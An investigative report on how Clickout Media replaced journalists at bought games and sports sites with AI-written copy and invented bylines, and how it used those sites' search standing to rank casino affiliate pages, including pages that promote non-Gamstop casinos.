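Archived copies of web pages are the next evidence to check, because an outside organisation keeps them and the publisher can't quietly rewrite them. They don't identify AI directly, but a chatbot is very unlikely to have written text archived before 2022, and copies from different dates can reveal a rewrite. Russell and colleagues used the Wayback Machine to find human-written stories from 2021 that a reporter appeared to have republished in 2025 with AI-assisted text.

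Of the signs that AI wrote an article, stray tags and leftover phrases vary the most in strength. If an article contains a sentence such as "Sure, here is your paragraph", somebody almost certainly pasted in text from a chatbot, though perhaps only one paragraph of it. Odd formatting or a strange topic label is much weaker evidence, because publishing software and careless editors produce those too. A clear result from an AI detector on several hundred words of ordinary prose would be stronger evidence than odd formatting but weaker than a leftover chatbot reply.

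Waugh found that some of Clickout's author portraits still had "ChatGPT" in their file names. The file names strongly suggest that the portraits came from ChatGPT and raise doubts about the authors, but they are weak evidence of who or what wrote the articles.

An author who can't be traced elsewhere is a good reason to distrust a byline, but a human may still have written the article. Press Gazette asked publications to confirm the identities of four prolific finance writers, and none could (Waugh, 2026, *Tech websites remove articles after failing to verify journalists exist*). Two of the sites removed the writers' articles. Some of the four appeared to have links to public relations firms, which can invent an author and have their own staff write the articles.

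Posting times are the weakest evidence, because any editor can schedule an article for early morning. A long run of articles posted at exact intervals would be stronger evidence, though it would suggest automatic publishing and not necessarily automatic writing.

### What this means for Touati's articles

Waugh reports no detector result for the five May articles or the 28 casino pages. This is surprising, since Press Gazette had used Pangram on other Clickout articles and the five were still online in July. The 100% scores for the "ESI Editorial Team" are for different articles, so they can't replace a test of these.

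The main evidence that AI wrote the May articles is Touati's own reading of them. He called them "obviously slop" and pointed to tags that he considered typical of AI. His opinion deserves some weight because he had used AI for research, and *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (2025) supports the idea that regular users can recognise AI writing. But he already knew that the articles were not his and had reason to be angry about them, so he was not judging blind. Waugh doesn't describe the tags, so they could be close to proof or worth very little. Touati's reading and the company's general use of AI make it likely that AI wrote the five articles, but a detector test or a screenshot of the tags would make the case much stronger.

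There is less evidence that AI wrote the casino pages. Waugh quotes their headlines and dates but reports no tags, detector scores or other signs of AI in the text. AI may well have written them, given what else Clickout's sites published, but nobody has yet shown it. If the pages are older guides, some of the text may be human writing that a machine translated or updated.

An AI detector can't establish whether Touati wrote the articles. He told Waugh that he never used AI to write finished copy, so a finding that the articles were AI-written would support his account only if that is true. His loss of access in March is better evidence because it does not depend on style. Clickout's removal of his name after he complained also fits his account, although a company might do the same just to avoid a legal dispute. His monthly invoices could also help if they list the articles he charged for.

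The evidence about style does not help identify who put the dismissed journalist's name on the articles. A detector would give the same text the same score under any byline. The only published evidence on this question is the change of byline in June, and it does not show who had filled in the author field before then.

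## How the sites replaced writers with AI

Clickout was planning to use AI writing well over a year before it cut most of its editorial staff in early 2026. Its job advert for a *Senior Content Editor*, from about September 2024, lists briefing "human content writers and AI content writers" among the editor's duties. "AI content writers" could mean programs or people who work with them, but both involve AI text. At the time, Touati was still choosing his own subjects at Techopedia.

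### Writing beside the casino pages

Former staff and freelancers at several sites told Waugh about a similar pattern. In the months after a takeover, casino articles started to appear, and managers told some writers to produce them. Others could keep covering their usual subjects, and they believed this was meant to protect the site's reputation. Their guess makes commercial sense, because a games site that stopped covering games would probably lose the authority Clickout had paid for. One former employee wrote no casino content at first, then wrote about bets and odds, and later saw AI articles appear.

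Staff told Waugh of pay as low as $1,200 a month for eight articles a day. Over 21 working days a month, that is about $7 an article, or about $7 an hour for a writer working eight-hour days.

GamesHub paid better, offering the writer on a trial period $135 for an eight-hour shift of about six stories in July 2025, according to Aftermath. That is about $22.50 a story, or nearly $17 an hour. The two figures don't fairly show how pay varied across the company, because the lower one is the bottom of a range that anonymous staff described, and Waugh doesn't say which country those writers lived in.

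The GamesHub writer said the rate was higher than in her earlier games-writing jobs. Others who worked for Clickout's sites told Aftermath that pay and conditions were better than at Valnet and Gamurs, two companies that own many games sites. Several freelancers disliked the gambling content, some on moral grounds, but they valued the steady work and said Clickout always paid on time.

Staff and freelancers at Videogamer, a British games site founded in 2004, told Waugh in February 2026 that Clickout still owed them money. The three GamesHub writers who walked out in July 2025 and made a video about it also went unpaid. According to documents that Aftermath saw, a manager suggested that Clickout would pay them what it owed and asked them to remove any "misleading or inaccurate" public content about the site, including the video. The writers never accepted the offer.

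### From a ban on AI to training in it

Liam Rondi worked for Clickout as a copywriter for two years, until early 2026. In Jeffreys's *Man says ‘no industry is safe’ after losing his job to AI*, Rondi says that company policy was once to dismiss anyone who wrote with AI. After a "sudden turnaround", writers had to embrace AI. Clickout gave them training and had them work on a mixture of human and AI text. Later it moved towards having them edit AI copy instead of writing from scratch. Rondi says the main aim was to publish as fast as possible.

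His account seems to conflict with the 2024 advert, which mentions AI content writers at a time when, he says, using AI could get a writer dismissed. Both could be accurate if the ban covered only people hired to write their own copy, or if the rules varied between sites.

Touati told Waugh that, at the later stage, managers constantly encouraged writers to use AI for articles and said it was "almost impossible to get by without AI these days". Staff also got a video on how to "humanise" AI-written articles. Touati let it play without paying attention, so he can say little about what it taught.

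Humanising AI copy generally means editing it to read as though a person wrote it. Much of this is ordinary editing, such as cutting clichés and adding detail. It can also mean hiding the use of AI from readers, search engines and detectors. The invented reporters on Clickout's sites make it more plausible that the video was about hiding AI use, but the word "humanise" alone doesn't show that it was.

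Clickout also tracked how much AI went into each article. Aftermath saw color-coded labels in the company's work-management software: green for "AI Minor", yellow for "AI Standard" and red for "AI Significant". Another label, "Human Dominant", marked articles written mostly by people. At The Escapist, several game guides were labeled "AI Significant". Most of the site's content at the time was labeled "Human Dominant", including news stories such as one on Sony's decision to close the game studio Bluepoint.

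Nobody outside the company knows how it separates one label from the next, and "dominant" allows for a fair amount of AI. Still, the labels make it hard for Clickout to argue that it didn't know which of its articles AI had largely written.

The AI agents that could "emulate the style" of key staff are less well documented. An agent here is a language model with standing instructions to do a particular job. Aftermath got access to one made for a major gaming site and asked it why it existed. Its answers suggested that someone had instructed it to write casino news and cover game releases. However, language models can be wrong about their own instructions, and Aftermath could not establish who had created the agent. The accounts of several sources who described the agents are better evidence than its answers. Aftermath does not identify the staff whose styles the agents imitated, or any published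 article that an agent wrote.

### The cuts of February and March 2026

Clickout cut freelancers before staff. In February, Straw reported in *The Escapist and Other Gaming Sites Pivot To AI, Hold Mass Layoffs* that the company had begun dropping freelancers and had paused all new freelance hiring a week before it told its staff they were being laid off. Almost all the editorial staff were to lose their jobs, leaving a "skeleton crew" of "AI Editors". Straw also recalled that in 2024 Clickout had a reputation as "one of the leading digital companies providing job security for journalists", though the source of that praise is unclear.

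The main cuts seem to have come in mid-February. On 26 February the games site Kotaku reported that Videogamer's staff had lost their jobs the week before. At GamesHub, every story after 13 February carried the byline of Tanaka Haruto, whose portrait's file name contained "Gemini_Generated_Image". Gemini is Google's AI model.

The best-known figure for the job losses is an estimate of "up to 20" staff across The Escapist, Videogamer and Esports Insider. Waugh wrote that this many were "believed to have been fired" and did not say whether the number included freelancers. The later figure of at least five writers at Esports Insider can't be added to it, because some of the five may already be among the 20. There is no published total for the whole network.

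Nobody could tell how many human writers the sites still had, perhaps partly because people were afraid to talk. Straw reported a belief that departing employees had to sign non-disclosure agreements or risk losing their severance pay, and The A.V. Club gave this as part of the reason for the uncertainty. Clickout has not confirmed the requirement, and a few staff announced their redundancies publicly.

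Cat Bussell, Videogamer's features editor, told Aftermath that Clickout had offered her a role as an "AI editor" without saying what it involved. She turned it down and called the idea "unethical in the extreme". Many of her colleagues across the company also refused. Videogamer staff gave Waugh a slightly different account, in which the company froze budgets and told people to reapply for new roles training AI "writers", which were probably the same jobs.

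Rondi's last months at the company give some idea of what an AI editor would do. He says the AI copy had so many factual errors that correcting an article took him at least as long as writing it himself. Gambling articles were a particular problem because mistakes in them matter more. He also says much of the model's output repeated AI-written text from elsewhere that was already wrong.

If Rondi is right, Clickout could not have saved much on labour by having people correct AI articles properly. At GamesHub's rate of nearly $17 an hour, 25 minutes of editing would cost about $7, which is what the worst-paid writers received for a whole article. Ten minutes of editing would cost under $3. Larger savings therefore come from checking less, or from using a model that makes fewer mistakes than the ones Rondi worked with.

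Rondi lost his job on what he calls a "random Monday", when someone in human resources he had never met phoned him. He moved to other freelance work, but the client then emailed to say it would stop using freelance writers and bring in AI tools. He lost both jobs within 40 days.

The redundancies at Esports Insider followed in March. By the end of that month, Waugh had concluded that Clickout was giving up its practice of keeping some human writers to maintain a site's authority. A former employee said that new "AI writers" were expected at the British sports sites. The cuts continued into the autumn at Gambling Insider, a trade publication associated with Clickout, where journalists described job losses after a Google penalty in September. Abu-Fadel reports that some of the casino articles there have a human-written introduction above text that appears to be AI-generated.

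### How to make an invented reporter

An invented reporter is an author profile for a person who does not exist, with a made-up biography and usually an AI-generated portrait. Brian Merrygold of Videogamer is the best-documented example on Clickout's sites.

The portrait came from ChatGPT, and whoever uploaded it kept the original file name, which includes "Oct-20-2025-11_57_34-AM", presumably when the picture was made. Merrygold's account on X also dates from October 2025, and Kotaku found no trace of him online before that. His biography called him "an experienced iGaming and sports betting analyst" (iGaming means online gambling) and "a lifelong gamer at heart". Waugh ran the biography through Pangram, which labelled it AI-generated.

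Benny Carter, who appeared on the same site at about the same time, claimed more impressive credentials. His profile described "a veteran gaming journalist with 10+ years' experience" and said he had an MA in Media and Communications from Oxford University. The university told Aftermath that it had no record of him, that it offers no Master of Arts courses, and that it knew of no current or past degree there called "Media and Communications". Inventing a degree is risky because anyone can check it by emailing the university. Most of the other claims, such as ten years of unspecified experience, are too vague to disprove.

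The last step is to give the author a social media presence. Carter's profile linked to a generic, mostly empty X account. GamesHub went a little further with Maelis Hartley, who published more than 100 articles on gambling from July 2025. Her first post on X promoted a guide to American online casinos. The only reply, "Nice one, Maelis! Really solid roundup", came from Ella Wren, a GamesHub "editor" whose account was new that month. Wren's face was in the gallery of apparently AI-generated portraits that the trial writer had found in GamesHub's publishing system.

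Aftermath found no other sign of Hartley online. Within a month or so, her portrait changed from a brunette woman with a long neck to a woman with short hair, a larger nose and different eyes. The face of another GamesHub author, Isla Hamilton, also changed. These changes are hard to explain innocently, although a real person could in principle have been writing behind either profile.

The dates also help explain why a betting analyst reviewed a horror game. Merrygold's portrait and X account were four months old when Videogamer lost its human staff. Sources told Kotaku that Clickout began publishing AI articles in the site's casino and gambling sections at about the time the accounts appeared, and extended them to news, reviews and features only after the February cuts. Merrygold was probably created for the casino pages, and nobody rewrote his biography when his byline was used for game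 coverage after the journalists left.

Kotaku's sources also said that the site had replaced the names of human writers on older articles with invented ones. During this time, every story on Videogamer opened with a statement that began "You can trust VideoGamer" and described a team of experts who spend hours testing games.

### The Resident Evil Requiem review

In February 2026 Videogamer published a review under Merrygold's name of *Resident Evil Requiem*, a big horror game released that month. The review gave the game nine out of ten. Metacritic, a website that collects and averages critics' scores, included it in its launch-day roundup.

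Readers objected almost at once that the writing sounded like AI and that Merrygold did not seem to exist, and one found the portrait's file name. Kotaku noted that the review was full of clichés and had few specifics about how the game plays. The review compared the game to a "chainsaw-revving, blood-soaked testament", for example. Several AI-text detectors also flagged the review.

Coleman, in *Legacy Games Media Site VideoGamer Completely Removed From Google*, gives a good explanation for why the review was so empty. Publishers lend critics games before release on condition that nobody publishes a review before an agreed time, the embargo. When a review is published the moment the embargo ends, there are no earlier reviews to borrow from, so a model that can't play the game has only the marketing to use. Merrygold's review included pre-release material, even the pre-order bonuses. Coleman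 wrote this for TheGamer, whose owner, Valnet, also owns a rival to Metacritic, but the explanation fits the text well.

A fake score can do some damage. According to PC Gamer's *An AI-generated review of Resident Evil Requiem*, the developers of *Fallout: New Vegas* missed out on bonuses because the game's Metacritic average was too low. However, one review among many moves an average only slightly.

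Metacritic removed the review on 26 February. Its co-founder Marc Doyle told Kotaku that Metacritic had also taken down "a handful" of Videogamer's other reviews from 2026, including one of a Pokémon game from three days earlier. Aftermath reports that Metacritic removed the whole site from its database. That would go further than what Doyle told Kotaku, but it fits the policy he described to several outlets. Under that policy, Metacritic deletes any AI-generated review it finds and cuts ties with the publication indefinitely while it investigates.

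Doyle said that Metacritic vets publications carefully when it adds them, and that problems can arise after a sale or when the writers change. Videogamer had earned its place on Metacritic over many years under other owners, and it kept that place when it was sold. Clickout exploited the same weakness in search engines.

### What the football reports got wrong

The clearest factual errors appeared on three sports sites. In *AI reporters churn out error-strewn stories for football websites*, Waugh (2026) examined Football Blog, Sportscasting and She Kicks, the website of a women's football magazine founded in 1996. Each site had a new, very prolific author with an apparently AI-generated portrait and almost no presence elsewhere online.

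She Kicks published a report on the 2026 Women's FA Cup final between Manchester City and Brighton that gave the score as 2-0 instead of 4-0. The scorers and the descriptions of the goals were also wrong. Several of the players it mentioned were not in either team or had already left their club. It named City's manager as Gareth Taylor, who had left the year before and was now managing Liverpool, and attributed quotations to him that appear to be made up. The site soon took the report down, but OneFootball, a football news app, had already reprinted it.

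Another She Kicks report named Matt Beard as manager of Liverpool's women's team. Beard had left the club in 2025 and died that September.

Many of these errors were once true. A language model learns from text collected up to a certain date, and if nobody gives it newer information, it will tend to name the managers and players from that text. The false score and goals can't be outdated facts, so the model probably invented them because it had no information about the match. Anyone could have supplied that information or let the model search for it. The report is therefore better evidence of how carelessly someone set up and checked the system than of what AI could do in 2026.

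The Sportscasting case was harder to spot. An article based on England footballer Declan Rice's interview with British *Vogue* included remarks about the friendly mood in the squad, with no cliques and every player treated the same, whether he had 100 caps or none. Waugh could not find those remarks in the interview or anywhere else online. Few readers would think to check them because they are pleasant and believable. Unlike a wrong score, which embarrasses the site, an invented quotation attributes words to a real person who never said them, so Rice has roughly the same complaint as Touati.

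Football Blog used an AI-generated picture of the Tottenham manager, Roberto De Zerbi, to illustrate a story about a press conference. The picture looked nothing like the real event.

### Why Touati lost his work

In early 2026, managers told Touati that they had dropped other freelancers because work was short and AI had "upscaled" everyone's output. In a later message about his own job, they blamed the de-indexing of Esports Insider and weak income at The Escapist. By his account, nobody told him that AI was replacing him.

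The Google explanation is credible because The Esports Radar independently attributed the redundancies at Esports Insider to the penalty, and Touati had written for both sites named in the message.

The penalty can't explain all the cuts, though, because many came before it. Straw named Esports Insider among the sites affected in February, and the penalty followed in early March. Videogamer also lost its staff in February but didn't drop out of Google's results until March. This order suggests that the company chose AI for Videogamer while the site still had its search traffic. Clickout may already have been worried about traffic, since visits to GamesHub from search had halved the previous September, but the February cuts look more planned than forced by a crisis.

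After the Techopedia penalty, a manager moved Touati to another site, but nobody did so after the Esports Insider penalty. By then the company had paused freelance hiring and expected its remaining people to produce more with AI. It also had fewer sites that were doing well enough to take him. Many of his Techopedia colleagues had lost their jobs after the first penalty, so he may have been lucky to be moved that time.

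Touati's refusal to write with AI could also have counted against him. If managers judged writers by output, he would have compared badly with colleagues who used AI. Nobody is reported to have told him this.

Money was probably a factor in the wider cuts. Finixio's turnover fell from £40 million in the year to September 2024 to £1.97 million the year after, and it lost £1.7 million that year. But a fall that steep may mean the business moved to another company, since all the employees' jobs ended in 2024, according to the accounts. Abu-Fadel rightly warns that the figures don't show why any particular journalist lost work.

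Most likely, the loss of Google traffic ended Touati's job when it did, and AI made the company less willing to find him another. Later events at Esports Insider support this. Clickout appealed against the penalty, and by June the site ranked first in Britain for a popular casino search. If lost traffic had been the only problem, the company could have brought some writers back. No report mentions any who returned, and the site went on to publish AI-flagged articles credited to the "ESI Editorial Team".

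### AI and journalism jobs elsewhere

Clickout's sites are an extreme case. Most news publishers need readers to come back, so they lose something when a match report has the wrong score. An affiliate business earns its money when a visitor from a search clicks on a casino link, even if that visitor never reads another article. Such a company can replace its writers with AI that does the job worse, which is what Rondi says Clickout did. His case and the football reports are evidence that journalists can lose their jobs to AI before it can match their work, but they are poor evidence about what would happen at a newspaper that had to correct the errors.

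Games journalism was also losing jobs for other reasons. VGC's *TheGamer website suffers widespread editorial layoffs* described the site's 2025 cuts as the latest in a series across games media. The A.V. Club noted that layoffs often follow a sale, as they did when Valnet bought the games site Polygon. Clickout's sites had recently changed hands too, and some of their writers might have lost their jobs under any new owner. Patrick Garratt, who edits a newsletter for the games industry, told Waugh that AI was becoming "too tempting for some to ignore" in a business where people already worried about survival.

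Wider figures on journalism job cuts don't show how much AI contributes to them. Tobitt (2026), in *More than 3,000 journalism job cuts tracked in UK and US*, counted at least 3,444 cuts in 2025, 11% fewer than in 2024, even though AI had improved a great deal. The count relies on company announcements and media reports, so it would easily miss freelances whose clients stop sending work, and freelances were the first to be let go by Clickout.

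## How a bought news site earns money from casino links

The German casino pages under Touati's name cover narrow subjects, such as casinos that accept Google Pay. People who search for that have probably already decided to gamble and are choosing where to deposit, so they are worth a lot to a casino. Videogamer had similar pages, and Aftermath found one about British casinos that accept Skrill, an online payment service. An affiliate's main difficulty is getting such a page near the top of the search results, because many other affiliates want the same readers.

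### Hosting deals and purchases

An affiliate can get its pages onto a trusted site by paying the owner to host them or by buying the site. Hosting deals with big publishers used to be very profitable. In *The Billion-Dollar World of Parasite SEO*, the online marketer Lars Lofgren estimated that Forbes Marketplace, which ran affiliate pages under the Forbes name, took in at least $400 million a year.

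In 2024 Google began acting against such arrangements. The trade publication iGB Affiliate reported that traffic to CNN, Forbes Advisor and other well-known sites fell sharply, and that two large affiliates, Better Collective and Catena Media, ended partnerships with publishers and laid off writers. This made buying a site more attractive. An owner doesn't need a publisher's consent, although Google can still penalise the site.

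Finixio had its own sites by then. SBC News' *Finixio recruits Sacha Kinser as Head of Gambling Content* (2023) put its betting and gaming network at 20 websites with 24 staff writers, and named Sportslens as a flagship. Waugh reported that by March 2026 the company had abandoned Sportslens, which no longer came up in a Google search for its own name. If a flagship can go from growth to abandonment in little more than two years, the company has to recover a site's purchase price quickly.

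GamesHub went quiet after its sale at the end of May 2025 and came back in mid-July with lists of online casinos among the games news. Its menu had a gambling tab, and a new editorial policy page stressed expertise in "online casinos, sports betting, and poker" without discussing video games. The site later added separate casino guides for Australia and Ireland.

Lofgren examined GamesHub for Aftermath in August 2025 with Ahrefs, a tool that estimates search traffic. It was ranking better than it had for at least two years, and most of the extra traffic came from the casino pages. In some countries it appeared on the first page of results for "crypto casino".

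Football Blog went further and dropped its old subject. By March 2026 its front page had one large article, on the best non-Gamstop casinos.

### Why an old site ranks faster

Search engines treat a link from another site as a sign that a page is worth reading. News sites collect these links over years because other reporters, fans and companies cite their stories. Hardly anyone links to a new casino guide without being paid.

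When Clickout reportedly bought Gambling Insider, a gambling trade publication, in 2025, the founders kept the rest of their business and moved to a new web address. Yang reports figures for both addresses from Kevin Dunne, a search specialist. The old address dated from 1998 and had about 528,000 incoming links from 15,600 sites. The new one, registered in 2018, had 67 links from 64 sites. The number of linking sites is probably the better measure, because one site can link to another thousands of times.

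A casino page can rank higher in search results when other pages on the same site link to it. When someone at GamesHub added casino links to almost all the old news articles, every article that other sites had cited could pass some of its search standing to the casino guides. Few people read a two-year-old news story about a game, so the search benefit was probably worth more than the readers.

Yang (2025), in *The evil duo*, quotes the search consultant Martin McGarry as saying that an expired web address with nearly 80,000 incoming links can sell at auction for as little as £5,000. Buyers fill it with casino pages, which rank highly for a short time, and then move on to the next address. This is how the Brexit Party's old site became a guide to non-Gamstop casinos.

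Search ranking helps explain why someone would pay millions for a working news site. In *iGaming SEO 2026 (James Dooley Interviews Charles Floate)*, on the James Dooley Podcast, the marketer Charles Floate said that Google can detect the gap in ownership when an address expires and gives it less credit afterwards, while an old site that never lapsed keeps more of its standing. Floate also said that he manipulates clicks to push pages on such sites up the results, so he knows the trade well but is not a neutral source.

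Real journalists may help in other ways. Other sites linked to their old articles, so deleting those articles would lose part of what the buyer paid for. New reporting attracts more links and makes the site look like a working publication to anyone who checks. A genuine byline could also reassure readers, though none of the reporting on Clickout shows that Touati's name raised a page's ranking or brought a casino any customers.

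### How the casino pays

Each affiliate link carries a code. When a reader follows the link and opens an account, the casino uses the code to credit the affiliate with a new customer.

On a 2023 podcast, Danish SEO expert Kristoffer Holten gave the clearest description of what happens next. His connection to Clickout is reported but not confirmed. In March 2026 Waugh wrote only that people believed Holten was linked to the company, and in June Waugh called him "Clickout Media's Kristoffer Holten" without saying what had changed. Holten did not respond to the interview request in March. His account is useful evidence about the trade, but it doesn't establish the terms of Clickout's contracts.

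Holten described three kinds of payment. A casino can pay a fixed fee for each customer the site refers (known as "cost per acquisition", or CPA). It can pay a flat fee for placement, even for a banner that nobody clicks. Or it can pay a share of its revenue from referred customers, which Holten said could reach 35% of the money they lost.

With a fixed fee, the affiliate earns the same whether a customer gambles once or for ten years. With a revenue share, it keeps earning for as long as the customer keeps losing, and it earns the most from the heaviest losers, so it has a financial reason to look for heavy gamblers.

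Contract terms can also reduce what an affiliate earns from its share. *Casino Affiliate Programs* (Ramiro, 2026) includes "negative carryover" among the terms that affiliates should compare. Suppose an affiliate with a 35% share has one customer, who wins £1,000 in June and loses £1,500 in July. Without carryover, the affiliate gets nothing for June and £525 for July. With carryover, the casino first subtracts its June loss from its July revenue, so the affiliate gets 35% of £500, or £175. Casinos often subtract bonuses and payment costs too.

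Affiliates of unlicensed casinos work on similar terms. Investigate Europe's *Social media influencers steer millions of Europeans to unlicensed gambling websites* found that streamers earn money when a viewer opens an account through them and typically also take a share of revenue.

### What Gambling Insider has to earn

Gambling Insider reportedly sold for £12–14 million. That was much more than Holten had suggested in 2023, when he spoke of paying up to "a few million dollars" for a site.

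At a 35% share, the losses needed to recover the price are:

£12 million ÷ 0.35 = £34.3 million

£14 million ÷ 0.35 = £40 million

Gamblers would therefore have to lose about £34–40 million through the site's links before Clickout got its money back, not counting writers, software and all other costs. At a 25% share, they would have to lose £48–56 million.

To recover £12 million in three years, the site would need to earn about £333,000 a month in commission. Yang puts its traffic at the time of the sale at around 36,900 visits a month, so each visit would have to bring in about £9. Most of those visitors presumably worked in the gambling industry and weren't looking for somewhere to play. At the 418,000 monthly visits that Ahrefs estimated for Esports Insider in June 2026, each visit would have to bring in about 80p. The purchase makes sense only if casino pages attract far more visitors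 than the trade news did.

People in the industry disagreed about whether the deal would make money. Simon Vincze of Casino Guru, a casino review site, thought the price "a bit expensive" for a bet that parasite SEO would keep working for years. Alex Kostin, who owns an affiliate business, called the deal logical. Kostin also thought chatbots and AI search summaries were more likely to quote old sites with good links, which would make such a site valuable beyond ordinary search results. But Google penalised the site in September 2026, less than a year after Yang reported the sale, so Vincze's doubts look well founded.

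### What Finixio's accounts show

Finixio's accounts at Companies House show a turnover of £40,018,524 for the year to 30 September 2024 and 72 employees, or about £556,000 per employee. The real workforce was probably larger, because freelancers such as Touati, who sent monthly invoices, would not normally count as employees.

The company still declared a loss of £3 million and, as Waugh notes, paid no tax. The casino pages may still have been profitable. Holten said the funds quickly went into buying new sites, and accounting rules generally spread the cost of such purchases over several years. If Google penalises a site, the company may also have to reduce that site's value in its accounts. The published summaries do not show how much of the loss came from either.

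Turnover then fell to £1.97 million in the year to September 2025, Abu-Fadel reports. All the employees' jobs ended three months into that year. At its previous rate, the company would have taken in about £10 million by then, so most of the income must have disappeared or moved elsewhere before the jobs ended.

Some of the revenue may really have disappeared, since Google penalised Techopedia twice in late 2024. But Clickout kept buying sites in 2025, and the reported price of Gambling Insider alone was six or seven times Finixio's turnover for that year. Finixio had current assets of about £20 million in September 2024, so it could conceivably have paid from reserves. Another company in the group seems more likely to have bought the sites and collected the commission.

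Two other details are consistent with a move. Carter (2023), in *Finixio recruits Kinser from Game Lounge to head up gambling content*, described Finixio as headquartered in London, whereas Jobicy places Clickout's headquarters in Malta. Finixio also cancelled some of its shares on 31 December 2024, just as the jobs ended, according to its filing list at Companies House. Companies often do this after buying out a shareholder, so the cancellation could be part of a wider reorganisation or a coincidence.

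Clickout's owners may also earn money from the casinos themselves. In February, Waugh mentioned reports that a conglomerate involving Clickout had links to offshore cryptocurrency and poker sites, many with licences from Anjouan, an island in the Comoros. If the same people owned a casino and the affiliate that supplied its customers, they would keep the casino's 65% as well as the affiliate's 35%. Waugh doesn't say who made these reports or what evidence they had.

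The British accounts therefore can't show whether the whole business makes a profit. That would take the accounts of every company that owns the sites or receives money from the casinos, and nobody has published a list of those companies.

### Non-Gamstop casinos

Gamstop lets people in Britain block themselves from gambling sites. Since 2020 every online casino with a British licence has had to take part, so a non-Gamstop casino that accepts British customers has no British licence.

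Many people who search for "non-gamstop casino" have presumably used Gamstop to block themselves from gambling sites and want a way round it. In June 2026, Waugh found that Esports Insider ranked first in Britain for that search. Videogamer had a page on betting sites outside Gamstop, and Football Blog had devoted its front page to the subject.

The Gambling Commission, which regulates gambling in Britain, found that a significant proportion of people who use illegal sites had excluded themselves through Gamstop, according to the trade site SoloAzar. Others wanted better bonuses or to pay in cryptocurrency, and some did not realise that the site was illegal. Not every visitor to these casinos has an addiction, but a page with "non-Gamstop" in its headline is aimed at the people most at risk. A revenue share also makes these people valuable, because those who have had to block themselves are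 likely to lose more than a casual player.

Vincze told Yang that similar pages appear in every country with a national self-exclusion scheme. Germany launched its scheme, OASIS, in 2021, and within days Vincze saw affiliate sites ranking in searches for "non-OASIS casinos". The published reports don't say whether the German pages under Touati's name promoted casinos outside OASIS. If they did, they put his name on advice that could harm people trying to stop gambling.

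The number of people who use illegal casinos is hard to measure. A group of linked sites that includes MyStake attracted about 2.3 million British users a month between November 2025 and January 2026, according to web traffic analysis in the Guardian, cited in *Illegal gambling sites targeting people trying to quit* by The Christian Institute, which campaigns against gambling. Users spend hundreds of millions of minutes a month on illegal sites, according to Gambling Commission data in SBC News' *Gambling Commission data shows spike in UK black market VPN use* (2026). The data also suggests a large rise in the use of VPNs, which can make a British gambler appear to be in another country, so any estimate based on location is rough.

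### What the regulator does about affiliates

Promoting these casinos can be a crime under section 330 of the Gambling Act 2005, which makes it an offence to advertise unlawful gambling. John Hagan, a gambling lawyer, told Yang that the penalty can be a fine, imprisonment or both. The offence covers advertising intended to reach people in Great Britain, even if the web address ends in ".com" instead of ".co.uk".

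The Gambling Commission usually begins with a letter telling the company to stop. Its *Advertising by gambling operators* counts 260 such notices to advertisers under section 330 between January 2025 and February 2026. The casinos get separate notices, which now give them 48 hours instead of 14 days to block British customers.

If that doesn't work, the Gambling Commission can ask web hosts to suspend a site, and it asks Google and Bing to remove the pages from British results. Removal should hurt an affiliate badly because its customers come from search.

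The Gambling Commission's *Activity to tackle unlicensed gambling and outcomes* shows a steep increase in this work during 2026.

| Action or result | July to September 2025 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notices to advertisers and affiliates | 66 | 169 |
| Pages referred to search engines | 117,711 | 7,677,211 |
| Pages that search engines removed | 63,530 | 3,019,291 |
| Websites referred to search engines | 272 | 1,835 |
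| Websites that search engines removed | 246 | 1,339 |
| Sites or adverts that affiliates and advertisers took down | 21 | 19 |
| Prosecutions | 0 | 0 |

Referrals rose nearly sevenfold when counted by website, which is a better measure than pages because one site can have thousands of them. But affiliates and advertisers took down slightly fewer sites and adverts than a year earlier, even though they received far more notices. The notices seem to have little effect without help from the search engines. The Commission recorded one prosecution between April 2025 and September 2026, and its table does not show whether the defendant was an affiliate.

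The Commission's staff should have been able to find Esports Insider easily. Yang reports that every month they run searches such as "not on Gamstop" and collect the first five pages of Google results. Esports Insider ranked first for a very similar phrase. The table doesn't name the companies that received notices, and the press reports on Clickout don't mention any Commission action against it. The Commission may have acted privately or judged that the site broke no law.

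It is also unclear what the Gambling Commission has asked of Google. Someone requested the regulator's correspondence with the company in April 2026. In its response, *Google's UK search results into compliance with UK gambling regulation* (2026), the Commission confirmed that it held more information but withheld it on the grounds that disclosure would reveal its methods.

Licensed casinos could put pressure on affiliates too. Tim Miller, a senior official at the Commission, called in a January 2026 speech for joint action against affiliates that serve both licensed and illegal casinos, according to Focus Gaming News' *British Gambling Commission calls for industry alignment to combat illegal gambling*. An affiliate would then risk losing its licensed customers, but this would matter much less to a company that earns most of its income from offshore casinos.

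Vincze tried something similar in 2022, using Casino Guru's safety ratings to press casinos whose names appeared on non-Gamstop pages. Some denied involvement. He paused the project because he feared the more cooperative casinos would leave and the worst ones would take over the top search results.

### When buying a site counts as parasite SEO

Clickout could argue that the label "parasite SEO" does not apply to it because it publishes casino guides on its own sites rather than on someone else's. Publications often change owners and subjects, and a buyer has no general duty to keep covering video games.

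Lofgren told Aftermath that people in SEO don't all define "parasite SEO" the same way, and that buying a site and completely changing its content may not be a classic case. Holten also spoke of investing in "parasites" separately from buying sites to turn into casino and crypto sites.

Vince Nero of BuzzStream uses the term "parasite SEO" more broadly. He told Waugh that it comes in degrees and is "not all bad per se". It usually means paid articles in a special section of someone else's site. Nero considers buying the whole site a more extreme version and says Clickout does this. An anonymous SEO expert in Malta told Aftermath that Clickout runs the biggest and most successful parasite SEO network in online gambling.

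The broader definition fits GamesHub better. Clickout kept publishing games news there while the casino pages benefited from links that other sites had given to its games journalism. Buying the site gave Clickout the right to use those links, but the people who made them were recommending articles about games. Lofgren had doubts about the term, but he said it should "absolutely not" be easy to buy a games site and rank for casino searches.

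The defence is more persuasive for Football Blog, which openly became a gambling site, although its old football links still helped it rank. It is most persuasive for Gambling Insider, which covered casinos before the sale. Moving from news for the gambling industry to guides for gamblers changes the readership more than the subject, so an owner could reasonably argue that the old links were still relevant. The defence does not affect the law on unlicensed casinos, which applies to an advertiser whether or not it owns the site.

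## How Google penalises such sites, and how complaints hid the reporting

Google's spam policies on site reputation abuse, scaled content abuse and expired domain abuse could each cover a bought news site. Google announced all three in March 2024, in *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024). Clickout could defend its casino guides by saying that it publishes them on its own sites, but whether that would help depends on which policy a reviewer applies.

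### Site reputation abuse

Google's rule against parasite SEO applies when a site publishes third-party content mainly because the site already ranks well. One of Google's examples is a medical site with a low-quality advertising page about the "best casinos" that has little connection with the rest of the site.

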